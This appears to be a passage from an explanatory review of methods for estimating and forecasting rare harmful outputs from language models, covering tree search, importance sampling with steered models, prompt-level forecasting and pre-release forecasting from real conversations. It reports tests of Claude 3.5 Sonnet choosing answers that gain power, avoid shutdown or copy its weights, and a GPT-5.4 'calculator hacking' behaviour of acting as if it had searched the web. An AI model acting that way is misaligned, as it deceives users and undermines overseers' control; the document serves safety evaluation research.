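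To raise the lower limit above zero, Nazeri and colleagues treat all possible answers as a tree that branches at each token. The probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Their program uses the model's activations to search for branches that are likely to turn harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. If the program labels the answers correctly, the total can't exceed the true probability of harm, even if the search is poor.

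In one test with Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and put the probability of one between 0 and 5.2 percent. With the same number of generated tokens, the search showed that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million, though it could still be as high as about 5 percent. The search proves that a harmful answer is possible, but almost any text is possible under random decoding. A useful safety standard therefore needs to limit the probability of harmful answers rather than require that they be impossible.

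Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer. They steer the model's activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer to correct for the difference. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 5 in the unsafe version. Each time it appears, it counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of an answer. In 500 attempts it should appear about 100 times, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If they sampled the original model 500 times instead, they would have a 95 percent chance of never seeing the harmful answer.

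This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. Unlike the tree search, it gives no guaranteed limit, and it can fail if the unsafe version rarely produces the harmful answers that the original would give. Both methods need access to the model's internals, but GenCtrl does not.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) looks at many prompts instead of one. It measures each prompt's probability of causing a harmful output, then uses the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set of prompts. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻³ among 100 prompts and 10⁻² among 1,000, so that the exponent shrinks by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the highest probability would be about 5 percent among 10,000 prompts and about 13 percent among 100,000.

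Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as those tested, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

Some of Jones and colleagues' forecasts are also relevant to whether humans can keep control of AI. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer would increase its power, keep it from being shut down or copy its weights elsewhere. Their forecasts of its highest probability of choosing such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. But they acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in more open-ended situations.

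GenCtrl used another language model to write its starting contexts, whereas Williams and colleagues take theirs from real use. They cut off earlier ChatGPT conversations after a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. They used about 1.3 million conversations to forecast how often models would misbehave after release, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. OpenAI has started using the method in its safety reviews before releasing models.

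For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model, though they did beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test set-up and the real product.

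The method also can't reliably find failures that are very rare relative to the sample size. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.
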